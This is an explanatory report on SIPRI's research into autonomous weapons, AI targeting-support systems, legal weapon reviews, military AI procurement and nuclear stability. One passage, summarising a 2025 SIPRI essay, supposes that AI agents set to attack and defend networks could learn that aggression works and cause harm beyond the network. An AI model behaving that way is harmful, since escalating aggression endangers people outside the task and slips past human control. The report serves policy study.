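# SIPRI's research on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear stability

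## SIPRI and how it came to study military AI

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. Sweden set it up in 1966 after a decision by its parliament, and SIPRI says about 100 people work there. It is best known for its data on international arms sales, countries' military spending and the number of nuclear warheads. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of its researchers has also studied artificial intelligence (AI) in war. They work on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They also work on AI-enabled decision support systems (AI-DSS), which are software that gives assessments or possible targets to a human decision-maker. A third topic is how AI affects relations between nuclear-armed states.

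SIPRI works from open sources, meaning material that anyone could in principle obtain. Its reports present the views of their authors, not those of its governing board, an international panel of eight led by Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025) states that its findings are those of its authors and not the institutional views of SIPRI, its UN partner or the European Union, which funded it. Views on military AI attributed to SIPRI are therefore usually those of two or three named people.

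### Autonomous weapons and the duty to review them

SIPRI came to the subject through diplomacy. At the end of 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons, agreed to hold focused discussions on fully autonomous weapons from 2014. Ian Anthony and Chris Holland wrote about the new debate in the 2014 SIPRI Yearbook, in the chapter *Conventional arms control and military confidence building* by Anthony, Grip and Holland. On its web page *The governance of autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a ban, calls this SIPRI's first chapter on the subject. Anthony and Holland concluded that the legal framework had to develop, including in response to calls for a moratorium or a ban.

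The CCW has been the main forum ever since, and its procedure helps explain the kind of research SIPRI does for it. States met informally at first and then, from 2017, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). They decide by consensus, which means all 128 parties must agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. One state can therefore hold up the rest. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia did this in November 2026, when it blocked formal negotiations and left the parties to keep talking until 2028. A researcher who wants to be useful in such a forum has reason to look for positions that opponents of a treaty might also accept.

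In 2015 SIPRI approached autonomous weapons through existing law. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist who had joined the institute the year before, organised a seminar in Stockholm on how states check the legality of new weapons. The resulting paper, Boulanin (2015), *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, effectively began SIPRI's work on the law of autonomous weapons.

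The law in question is international humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires an attacker to establish that the target is military, and not a civilian, a civilian object or a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm.

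These judgements go out of date. It may be lawful to bomb an ammunition store at midnight but unlawful at noon, if a market has opened beside it. This is a problem for a weapon that picks its target some time after a soldier has switched it on. Boulanin wrote that in 2015 some weapons could already recognise simple targets such as tanks or radars on their own, but none could weigh military advantage against expected harm to civilians.

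Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Following guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin writes that reviewers first look for a specific treaty or customary rule against the weapon, such as the ban on blinding lasers. If they find none, they apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, or that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. If no rule fits, they turn to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 about the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

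Boulanin argued that reviewers of an autonomous weapon should also ask whether the system can comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The answer will often depend on where the armed forces plan to use it. A review can therefore set conditions, such as limits on how long the weapon may operate or what kind of target it may attack. These conditions then go into the rules of engagement.

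Much of the paper is about why this is hard. Weapon software can run to millions of lines of code. A weapon may also rely on satellites and ground radar that can fail separately, so testers have to work through many combinations of failure. Engineers had no reliable way of testing systems that adapt to their surroundings. Article 36 also sets no pass mark. A test may show that a weapon recognises a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, and Boulanin thought that reviewers could decide only case by case whether that was good enough.

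The larger problem was that hardly any states did the reviews. Of the 174 parties to the protocol, only 12 to 15 were known to have a procedure. No international body supervises the reviews, and even established national review bodies have modest powers. Sweden's review delegation, which dates from 1974, handled two or three weapons a year and could not issue binding decisions, and Germany's steering group could only make recommendations. For Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, SIPRI sent governments a questionnaire and described the procedures of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six in mainland Europe, including Germany and Sweden. The compendium is a useful reference for a state that wants to build its own procedure, but it does not describe how China or Russia review weapons.

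By then the same two researchers had also surveyed autonomy in existing weapons, and SIPRI released the survey in the week of the GGE's first meeting in 2017.

### The nuclear work

The second line of research began in September 2017, when Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, gave SIPRI $400,000 to study how machine learning and autonomy might affect nuclear operations. The grant was one of eight chosen from 50 proposals, according to the foundation's *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*. Boulanin led the project with Lora Saalman, who then directed SIPRI's programme on China and global security.

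Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. A state that could destroy its enemy's cities refrains from doing so because it expects the enemy to strike back with whatever survives. The threat works only if enough weapons, and the means of ordering their use, would survive a surprise attack, which specialists call a second-strike capability. If both sides have this capability and trust it, neither has much incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. This condition is called strategic stability. If one side comes to doubt that its forces would survive, it has a reason to build more of them, put them on higher alert or, at worst, use them early. A technology can therefore unsettle deterrence if a government fears what it might do, even if it does not yet work.

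The grant paid for 30 months of work, including workshops in Stockholm and others held with a Chinese institute and a Sri Lankan foundation. The last workshop, in New York, drew more than 25 people from 11 countries, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, according to EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*. SIPRI published the resulting reports in 2019 and 2020. In September 2024 Carnegie paid for a further 24 months of work. The new project focuses more narrowly on when AI in conventional forces might create pressure to escalate to nuclear war by accident, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)*.

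### The researchers, and the turn to civilian AI

Boulanin now directs SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. Laura Bruun, one of its researchers, writes mainly on what the laws of war permit and require, and on bias in military AI. Alexander Blanchard works on the ethics and control of military AI. He has compared autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems in work with Bruun, and has written with Netta Goussac on possible international policy for autonomous weapons. Goussac has also written on the legal limits on these weapons and, more recently, on how armed forces buy AI. Jules Palayer works on civilian AI and nuclear escalation.

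Other researchers have taken over part of the nuclear research, and Saalman is now an associate senior fellow. In recent papers listed by SIPRI, Fei Su, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Wilfred Wan wrote together on governing AI in connection with nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh also wrote on what AI can realistically do in nuclear forces and, with Palayer, on escalation.

Some of the group's work concerns civilian rather than military AI. From 2022 to 2025 SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs ran an EU-funded project on how civilian AI could endanger peace through deliberate misuse, accidents or slower effects on society. In its final report, Boulanin, Palayer and Charles Ovink recommend "responsible innovation", meaning that developers look for harmful uses of their work and act on them early. They doubt that developers will do enough of this unprompted, since the smaller companies they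 consulted commonly said that harmful second uses were rarely a top priority. They want governments to set minimum standards. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI on AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human guidance, Boulanin, Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva mainly argue that agents which behave well individually may still do harm together. If two states set agents to attack and defend computer networks, each agent might learn that aggression works, until the exchange had consequences outside the network. The essay calls for neutral test environments where agents from rival companies can be tested together, and for agreed norms of behaviour between agents. Its description of agents as fit only for fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights, is out of date; by late 2026 they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. That makes the proposal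 more urgent, although the essay's evidence for large-scale interaction is still a handful of experiments and an analogy with the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

### How the research is made

Most of this work consists of reading and talking to people. For the primer *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), SIPRI researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed experts. The civilian AI project included seven dialogues, six closed roundtables with companies and five workshops for graduate students, among other events. In January 2024, SIPRI ran a scenario exercise on the limits and requirements for autonomous weapons. A workshop on bias in February 2025 brought together governments, the ICRC, Palantir and OpenAI.

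Closed meetings are useful in this field because officials can speak more openly. A defence ministry's lawyer may explain at a private meeting in Stockholm how her government interprets a rule, but would be unlikely to do so in front of its adversaries in Geneva. If six such lawyers interpret the rule differently, the researcher has found a disagreement that no treaty text shows. Scenarios can also expose disagreements, because people who agree on "human control" in the abstract may disagree about who should have stopped a particular attack.

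These methods cannot produce a rate or a probability. Twenty-five experts may agree that AI could push a crisis towards nuclear use and still be unable to tell whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The experts are also not a representative sample, because the organisers choose whom to invite. The states at the 2015 seminar were France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and the USA. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so a reader cannot trace a claim to the official who made it. Boulanin was open about this, and presented the paper as his own reflection on the key points. Questionnaires have a different weakness, because a ministry can describe its review procedure at length without disclosing whether a review has ever stopped a weapon.

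Relying on open sources limits SIPRI's research on AI more than its work on older subjects. Outsiders can often spot an arms delivery, but they cannot see a missile's code, which, as Boulanin noted, states will probably keep highly classified.

### Who pays

SIPRI gets most of its income from external projects. According to the accounts in its *Annual Review 2025* (2026), these brought in 78.9 million Swedish kronor (SEK) in 2025, or 70 per cent of its operating income of SEK 112.6 million. The Swedish parliament's core grant provided SEK 28.4 million, or a quarter.

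The Swedish state's share is probably larger than the core grant suggests. The foreign ministry also gives SIPRI "strategic funding", which it cut from SEK 32.5 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2023. The government added SEK 14 million in 2025, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025). The core grant did not change that year, so the addition is presumably counted under projects, which would put Sweden's share nearer 38 per cent. Changes of this size matter to SIPRI, which made an operating loss of SEK 7.2 million in 2024. SIPRI links the independence of its research to stable, long-term funding.

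Several funders of SIPRI's AI work have a stake in its subject. Sweden and Germany are parties to the CCW, as are the EU's other member states. In March 2026, Canada's defence department and SIPRI presented a SIPRI report on buying military AI at a side event during a GGE session. The event shows that the two work together, but it doesn't by itself show that the department paid SIPRI.

The clearest case is the 2015 seminar, which Germany's foreign ministry paid for and German participants attended. None of the six states represented was on Boulanin's list of states supporting a ban on autonomous weapons, and the paper recommends more exchange of information about national reviews, which all six could accept. Yet it also includes the figure that most weakens the case for relying on reviews alone, 12 to 15 states out of 174, which a paper written to please its funder would have played down.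 It says outright that this seriously undermines reviews as a control on autonomous weapons.

Funding more plausibly influences which questions SIPRI studies. Carnegie had invited proposals on technology and nuclear danger, Germany supported work on legal reviews, and the EU paid for the study of civilian AI. All the outside funders named here are Western. SIPRI's dependence on access may matter as much as money, since governments and companies attend its closed workshops by choice and can stop coming. SIPRI acknowledges that much of its work, including training for officials and closed-door dialogues, takes place "beyond public view". Readers can use public sources to check a report's legal arguments or descriptions of weapons, whoever funded it, but they can't check its account of what officials said in private.

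## What autonomy in weapons is, which weapons have it and who builds them

In the mid-2010s, governments disagreed about whether autonomous weapons already existed. Some defined autonomy broadly enough to include equipment that armies had owned for years, while others defined it so narrowly that it covered only machines nobody had built. Boulanin wrote his 2016 primer to help diplomats in Geneva clear up this confusion. He defined autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. That definition covers robot vacuum cleaners as well as missiles, so his next step, asking which task the machine performs, is more useful.

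### Why the function matters more than the weapon

Boulanin took from the defence analyst Paul Scharre three ways in which people judge a machine's autonomy. The first, which many people use, is by the human's role. A machine with a human "in the loop" needs a person's input at some stage. One with a human "on the loop" acts alone while a supervisor watches and can step in, and one with a human "out of the loop" acts with nobody in a position to intervene. The second way is more technical and is based on how well the machine handles uncertainty. People who use it call only the more sophisticated machines "autonomous", though experts disagree about where to draw the line. The third is by which tasks the machine does by itself.

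Boulanin chose to look at tasks, and he and Maaike Verbruggen did the same in SIPRI's 2017 survey. A drone may take off, navigate and land without help and still release a bomb only when a pilot orders it to. Calling the whole drone "semi-autonomous" hides the fact that matters most. They sorted the tasks into five areas:

- mobility, such as navigation and landing
- targeting, from detecting a target to attacking it
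- intelligence, such as spotting intruders or mapping a building
- interoperability, meaning work with other machines or with troops
- health management, such as refuelling or detecting faults

The choice of definition has political consequences. The United States required only that a weapon could choose and attack its own targets. In 2017 the British defence ministry required a system to be "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction". Dozens of existing weapons met the American definition, but probably none met the British one. A government that used the British wording could support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any of its own weapons.

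Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the GGE to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" and to stop treating autonomous weapons as a general category. This approach helps in understanding the technology but makes it harder to draft a treaty, which must specify what it covers. The ICRC's definition avoids this problem by identifying an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them, regardless of how the weapon gets to the battlefield.

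Every autonomous function has three steps: sensors collect data and software interprets them, often by comparing them with stored patterns; a control program chooses a response; and a motor, a fin or a warhead carries it out. In a landmine, the middle step is a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on the mine is between two values. More elaborate programs contain a model of their surroundings and compare the likely results of different actions. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, calculates the quickest and most fuel-efficient route to its target in this way. A weapon's sophistication is a poor guide to how far it selects its own targets, since a person picks the Meteor's target but nobody picks the landmine's victim.

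A task is easier to automate when engineers can describe it exactly and predict the environment, so self-navigating machines came sooner in the air and under water than on land, where there are more obstacles and people. Computers recognise targets more easily when the targets are large and distinctive. Software of the time identified tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound, but it was much less reliable in bad weather or against a cluttered background. It could not detect whether civilians were near the target. It also made mistakes that a person would not. In one experiment, researchers changed a picture of a lion in a way no human eye could detect, and the software labelled it a library.

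Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that machine learning in weapons was still confined to research, because engineers could not predict how a trained system would react to unfamiliar data. That finding is now out of date. By October 2026, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) were describing AI in *AI: Seek and Destroy* as "an active, widespread reality on the battlefield". Armed forces had adopted it before engineers fully solved the prediction problem.

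### What the 2017 survey found

The survey describes the situation as of April 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen concentrated on weapons and unarmed military robots that were in service or under development in twelve large arms-producing countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They gathered information from trade guides, newspapers, company websites, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and used a colour code to mark how reliable the information was.

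The resulting dataset had 381 systems, but only 175 were weapons. 195 were unarmed, and the researchers could not establish whether the other 11 were armed. Mobility was the most common use of autonomy, in 277 systems, and 154 used it for some part of targeting.

Those 154 systems matter most to the debate over AWS. Of these, 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, and most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming fire. In 50 others, the software found or tracked targets and left the decision to fire to an operator. A further 31 also assisted an operator, but the researchers could not tell whether these systems could fire alone. The remaining 24, nearly all unarmed, passed on information about targets. Between 49 and 80 systems in the dataset could therefore attack by themselves.

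Air defences were the most widespread type. At least 89 countries had automatic ones, and the idea goes back to the Second World War. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. Crews supervise such systems and can stop them, but the survey includes a warning that human supervision can fail. In July 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly showed that an aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending warplane and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

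Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles by firing at rockets and missiles just before they hit. They are the clearest example of why armies want machines to fire unaided. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. One that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from 10 metres away. Nobody could approve each shot in that time. All 17 models in the dataset could complete the whole sequence alone, but only seven were in use. The American military, which had pioneered the technology, had not fielded any, partly because the explosions might kill civilians or friendly troops nearby.

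The researchers found only three models of robotic sentry, a gun turret that watches a border or a base. They were made in Israel and South Korea. These were the only weapons in the survey that used recognition software on people, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian. DODAAM, a South Korean company, designed its Super aEgis II to do everything from detection to firing by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which a person must enter a password and give the order to shoot. DODAAM said that all its customers used this mode.

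Boulanin and Verbruggen left guided munitions out of the dataset because mapping them would have required a separate study. Most such weapons steer themselves towards a target that a person has chosen, but the researchers described a few exceptions. One is the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile already in service. Its operator can assign it an area to search for armoured vehicles, and it reportedly rejects cars and buses. One of the survey's main findings, that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets on their own, therefore holds only if missiles like the Brimstone are left out.

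Loitering munitions circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Most had a remote operator. Four models in service could find, track and attack a target without one: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K, all Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had each begun to develop munitions with this ability but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of unease about the weapons. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own one that it could not control at all times.

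These numbers are better evidence that autonomous attack was already an established practice than of how common it was. Open sources both overstate and understate autonomy, because companies like to advertise it and armed forces like to conceal what their weapons can do. The United States also published far more about its research than China did. The survey concentrated on twelve countries, which did not include Iran, Poland or Turkey, although all three were already developing loitering munitions. A software update can also remove a weapon's need for permission to attack without changing its appearance. The figure of 49 is not a reliable estimate for 2026.

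### Two hard cases

The Harpy meets the definition of an AWS because nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. Before launch, its operators choose the area it may search and the kind of target it may attack. It then flies to that area, switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, and dives onto a source that matches.

The Harpy would hardly qualify as an AWS if the test were sophistication, because its decision is a simple comparison of signals. It came out of work that Israel began after its 1982 war in Lebanon, long before the recent advances in machine learning, and an AWS need not contain anything that people would now call AI. The functional definition is still right to include it, because the people who launch the munition do not know exactly which radar it will hit, when it will do so or who will be standing nearby. The Harpy NG can stay in the air for nine hours, long enough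 for much to change on the ground. Limits on area, time and type of target can reduce this uncertainty.

The other case is an AI-DSS that combines phone records and drone video into a list of suggested targets. An officer looks at each entry for a few seconds and approves it, and a pilot bombs the target. Because a person decides on each target, this is not an AWS. But if the officer approves whatever appears on the screen, the software has in practice chosen the target. Carrer and colleagues describe human oversight of Lavender and Gospel, two targeting systems that Israel has used in Gaza, as often little more than a "multi-second rubber stamp". Their account is strongly critical, and armed forces rarely publish the records that would show how carefully officers check targets.

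The 2017 survey barely touched on such software. Boulanin and Verbruggen mentioned reports that the United States had used machine learning to search the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. They classed this as intelligence rather than targeting, and noted that the analysis did not take place on board a weapon. Such software had no obvious place in a dataset of vehicles, turrets and launchers. But they also urged the GGE to look beyond targeting and consider how machines process intelligence. Few people did so for some years. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, still found that AI-DSS had received comparatively little attention.

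In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare how the two technologies affect human decisions, what unintended harm they might cause and what legal issues they raise. They pay particular attention to where each enters the targeting cycle, the sequence in which armed forces set objectives, find and vet targets, choose weapons, attack and assess the result. An AI-DSS that suggests targets is used before the attack, whereas an AWS like the Harpy selects and attacks a target itself.

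This difference in timing changes what the human decides. The officer with the list approves a particular person or building, but relies on information that software has already filtered. The Harpy's operator approves a kind of target within an area and never sees the one the weapon hits. If the Harpy picks the wrong radar, it does so moments before impact, when it may be too late to correct the error. An AI-DSS makes mistakes earlier, so someone could in principle catch them, but the same mistake may affect hundreds of entries.

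In both cases people depend on a machine whose output they may be unable to check. If 10 of 100 suggested targets are wrong, an officer who approves all 100 removes none of the errors and makes the process look safer than it is. The Vincennes shows that people can also go wrong when the machine is right. Whether an approval is a real check depends on the information people have as well as the time. Three seconds may be enough for an operator who can see a missile approaching on radar, but an officer who has only a name and a score, and cannot find out what they are based on, could not check the target even in three minutes.

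Blanchard and Bruun use the comparison to work out where existing policy already applies. IHL binds the attacker whichever technology is used. But talks about a treaty on AWS do not cover an AI-DSS, and an army could escape a ban on AWS by adding an approval button to the same software. States can regulate an AWS by restricting the weapon and the circumstances of its use. For an AI-DSS, they would do better to regulate the decision, by requiring that the person who approves a target sees the underlying evidence, has time to examine it, can refuse without penalty and records the decision.

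The comparison also partly addresses an objection in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that people ask whether AI is acceptable in war when they should ask about particular uses of it. The article distinguishes between software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and AI in weapons. It also discusses "last-mile targeting", in which a drone loses contact with its pilot and software guides it for the final stretch. If the pilot has already chosen a tank and the software only follows it, the drone resembles an ordinary guided missile. If the software loses that tank and picks another, the drone becomes an AWS for the last few seconds of its flight.

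The objection applies more to SIPRI's recent writing about "military AI" in general than to Boulanin's functional approach, which was already consistent with it in 2016. The broad term is still useful for problems that do not depend on what the software does, such as states increasingly buying software from companies that understand it better than they do.

### From arms makers to software companies

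Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems*, studied where the technology came from, because some governments feared that a treaty would hamper civilian research. Universities did most of the basic science and often stopped short of building weapons. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, let its researchers take military money only for basic and applied research. Government agencies funded projects too risky for anyone else, and companies turned the results into products. Boston Dynamics, which grew out of an MIT laboratory in 1992, developed its walking robots with the help of Pentagon contracts. Civilian and military work generally separated only at the development stage, when the eventual user's needs began to shape the work. Boulanin concluded that regulators should watch this stage.

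In this account, arms companies seldom developed a product without some assurance that the state, in effect their only customer, would buy it. Five of the largest American contractors together spent about $4 billion on research and development, less than half of what a company such as Microsoft or Toyota spent in a year. Civilian companies led in autonomy partly because they had more money and partly because their task was easier, since a hospital robot, for example, does not have to withstand attempts to deceive or destroy it. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen added that large civilian companies had little reason to want military contracts, which involved a lot of bureaucracy, relatively little money and strict terms on intellectual property. The two researchers therefore expected traditional arms companies to keep adapting civilian technology for military use.

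Civilian companies have since changed their minds about military work. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) describes some of the world's largest technology companies as key military suppliers and the technology and arms industries as "now fusing". Both organisations campaign on these issues, but SIPRI's figures also show newcomers growing in the arms industry. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes drones and the software to run them, entered SIPRI's list of the 100 largest arms companies for 2025. They grew faster than any other company on the list, according to Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026), and SIPRI said that both had "greatly increased" their involvement in military AI.

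The older companies are still major arms producers. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined arms revenues of the 100 companies at a record $766 billion, 7.7 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation. The ten largest earned 47 per cent of that total. The ranking is based on each company's total arms revenue, so it cannot show how much states spend on military AI.

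### Expertise, influence and contracts

In 2016 the companies depended on the state for orders. SIPRI's more recent work is about how states depend on companies. In November 2026 SIPRI published *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Blanchard and Bruun draw on that report's findings in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). They point out that private companies dominate the development of military AI and sometimes operate it. As governments begin to discuss international rules, many want these companies to take part.

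There is a good case for inviting companies to the talks. They build and maintain many of these systems, so they know which proposed safeguards would work, and they will have to put many of the rules into practice. Without them, the talks could easily produce rules that engineers don't know how to apply. The REAIM summits have included industry from the start, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect companies' views.

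Blanchard and Bruun warn of regulatory capture, in which companies' participation turns into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. States have insisted that decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states", but Blanchard and Bruun reply that a state may keep the formal power to decide and still not decide independently. They argue that states need "informed authority", which includes being able to set the terms on which companies take part. If a supplier told a ministry that logging every recommendation an AI-DSS makes was technically impossible, a ministry without its own engineers to check whether it was impossible or merely expensive would have to take the supplier's word or ask a competitor, who may have the same interest in the answer.

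This is a convincing account of how capture could happen. Showing that it has happened would take more evidence, such as a case where governments weakened a rule on a company's advice although independent experts thought the original would work. The timing favours the companies because governments have not settled what they want. They are due to discuss that in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, under a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee adopted on 30 October 2026. In September 2026, SIPRI itself held a closed two-day dialogue between states and companies on the lawful use of military AI. Outsiders cannot judge who influenced whom there or at SIPRI's other closed meetings.

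Governments have the most power over a supplier before they sign the contract. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, examine how armed forces identify what they lack, invite and compare offers, and test what they receive. They want states to adapt these procedures so that general promises about responsible AI have practical effect. They also recommend that states publish clear expectations for suppliers and discuss procurement in international talks. A contract could require a company to hand over test results, give the state's legal reviewers access to the software and report any update that changes how the system selects targets. Without such terms, a ministry may find after signing that it has no right to inspect what it has bought.

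Terms like these can deter suppliers. Strict conditions on intellectual property were among the reasons civilian companies avoided military work a decade ago, and a company with plenty of other customers can still turn down the contract. The Pentagon can insist on more than a small country that buys a finished product from one of a handful of suppliers. Small buyers would gain the most from the recommendation to discuss procurement internationally, because it is harder for a supplier to refuse twenty buyers with the same demands than to refuse one.

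## Human control and legal limits on autonomous weapons

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) examined how much control people must keep over an autonomous weapon system and how they could exercise it. SIPRI and the ICRC ran the project jointly and held a workshop in June 2019 where experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. No single set of safeguards suited every attack, but the report sets out two general requirements. Users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where they use it, and they must exercise their own judgement and intent in each specific attack, though neither requirement means that somebody has to steer the weapon.

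### Why people should keep control

The legal case begins with the proportionality judgements that international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. A programmer cannot reduce these to a formula, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and a judgement can go out of date after launch. People can limit a weapon's effects only if they can foresee them. Even a weapon that follows a simple fixed rule is hard to predict, because its user cannot know where the conditions that trigger the rule will occur, and a weapon that keeps learning after launch is even harder to predict.

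People who judge the ethics of an AWS only by results will ask whether it harms fewer civilians than the alternatives, while those who care about how people make the decision will also ask whether any human decided that this particular person should die. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a soldier who may lawfully shoot can still choose not to, whereas an AWS fires whenever the sensor data match its target profile. They add that a strict version of this argument would rule out almost every AWS, except perhaps those used against unoccupied military targets such as incoming missiles.

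Armed forces themselves want human control because they need weapons that fit the plan and do not kill their own troops. But people are poor at supervising machines that usually work. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, and the commander in charge described the crews' task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed that safe staffing requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. A drone with one payload would therefore need three people, which is a problem for armies that hope autonomy will make up for a shortage of soldiers.

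### Three kinds of control, and a weapon that hunts radars

Boulanin and colleagues sort the practical measures for human control into limits on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on the environment, and human–machine interaction. These measures work together when, for example, a commander might use a loitering munition like the Harpy to destroy an air-defence radar before friendly aircraft arrive.

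A commander can set parameters that restrict the munition's target profile to the signal of one military radar type, confine its search to a circle around the radar's last known position, and make it destroy itself if it finds nothing within 20 minutes. Cutting the search radius from 50 kilometres to 5 reduces the area from about 7,850 square kilometres to about 79. These limits prevent many mistakes, but the commander cannot tell from them whether the radar truck has parked beside a block of flats.

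Controls on the environment deal with that risk. At sea, a navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships away. On land, an attacker can hardly keep civilians out of enemy territory, so the commander would have to pick an area without civilians, such as a remote military site, and check it shortly before launch. If the radar is in a town, the commander largely cannot use this kind of control.

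The commander would then have to rely more on human–machine interaction. An operator with a video link could look at the radar's surroundings and call off the attack if there was enough time between detection and impact. But an enemy with air defences may also be able to jam the link. The commander could program the munition to abandon its mission whenever it loses contact, but the enemy could then defeat it by jamming. This would also give up one of the main attractions of an AWS, which is that it works without a link. The remaining options are to limit the munition to a smaller area, shorten its search or use a different weapon.

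The scheme applies to old and new technology alike, and it requires a commander to compensate for a weak safeguard with a stronger one elsewhere. It does not settle how much control is enough, such as whether 20 minutes is acceptable and two hours is too long. The authors thought it might be counterproductive to set detailed technical rules for control. That is sensible for a treaty meant to last, but it leaves the hardest decisions to each army.

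### What the law already restricts

SIPRI then examined how much of this is already required by existing law. The main studies are *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) and *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023). Their argument has three premises.

1. IHL binds states and people. It does not bind machines, so a person must still comply with it when a weapon selects the target.
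2. Its rules call for judgements about context, such as whether a fighter has surrendered or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
3. Nobody can make those judgements about an attack without being able to foresee the weapon's effects and limit them.

IHL therefore forbids some uses of AWS even without a new treaty. If users cannot reasonably predict what a weapon will attack, or cannot confine its effects to lawful targets, they may not use it.

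States accepted the first premise in 2019, in 11 guiding principles agreed by the GGE. The serious disagreement is over the second. Some governments treat IHL as rules about effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines if the results are lawful. Others believe that IHL also requires a human to make the judgement. The difference would matter most if an AWS made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers, because the first reading would allow an army to leave it unsupervised and the second would still forbid this.

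The United States and the United Kingdom have argued that, where technology and circumstances allow, people can exercise their judgement well before a weapon engages a target. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and other states doubt whether software can take over such judgements. Bruun and colleagues ask governments to specify whether the limits they see are legal or technical. The distinction matters because better engineering can remove a technical limit but not a legal one.

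International humanitarian law (IHL) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". The legality of using radar-hunting munitions depends partly on how this disputed phrase is interpreted. If a class of targets is specific enough, the commander may send the munition after any radar of the chosen type within the circle. If the phrase means one particular target, most uses of such a munition are unlawful, because nobody has chosen the individual radar.

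Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. In the joint study with the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues said it begins when someone activates the weapon, since anything that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. Others say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. If an attack begins at activation, the user of a weapon that flies for nine hours could be required to do everything feasible throughout the flight to call off the attack if the facts change.

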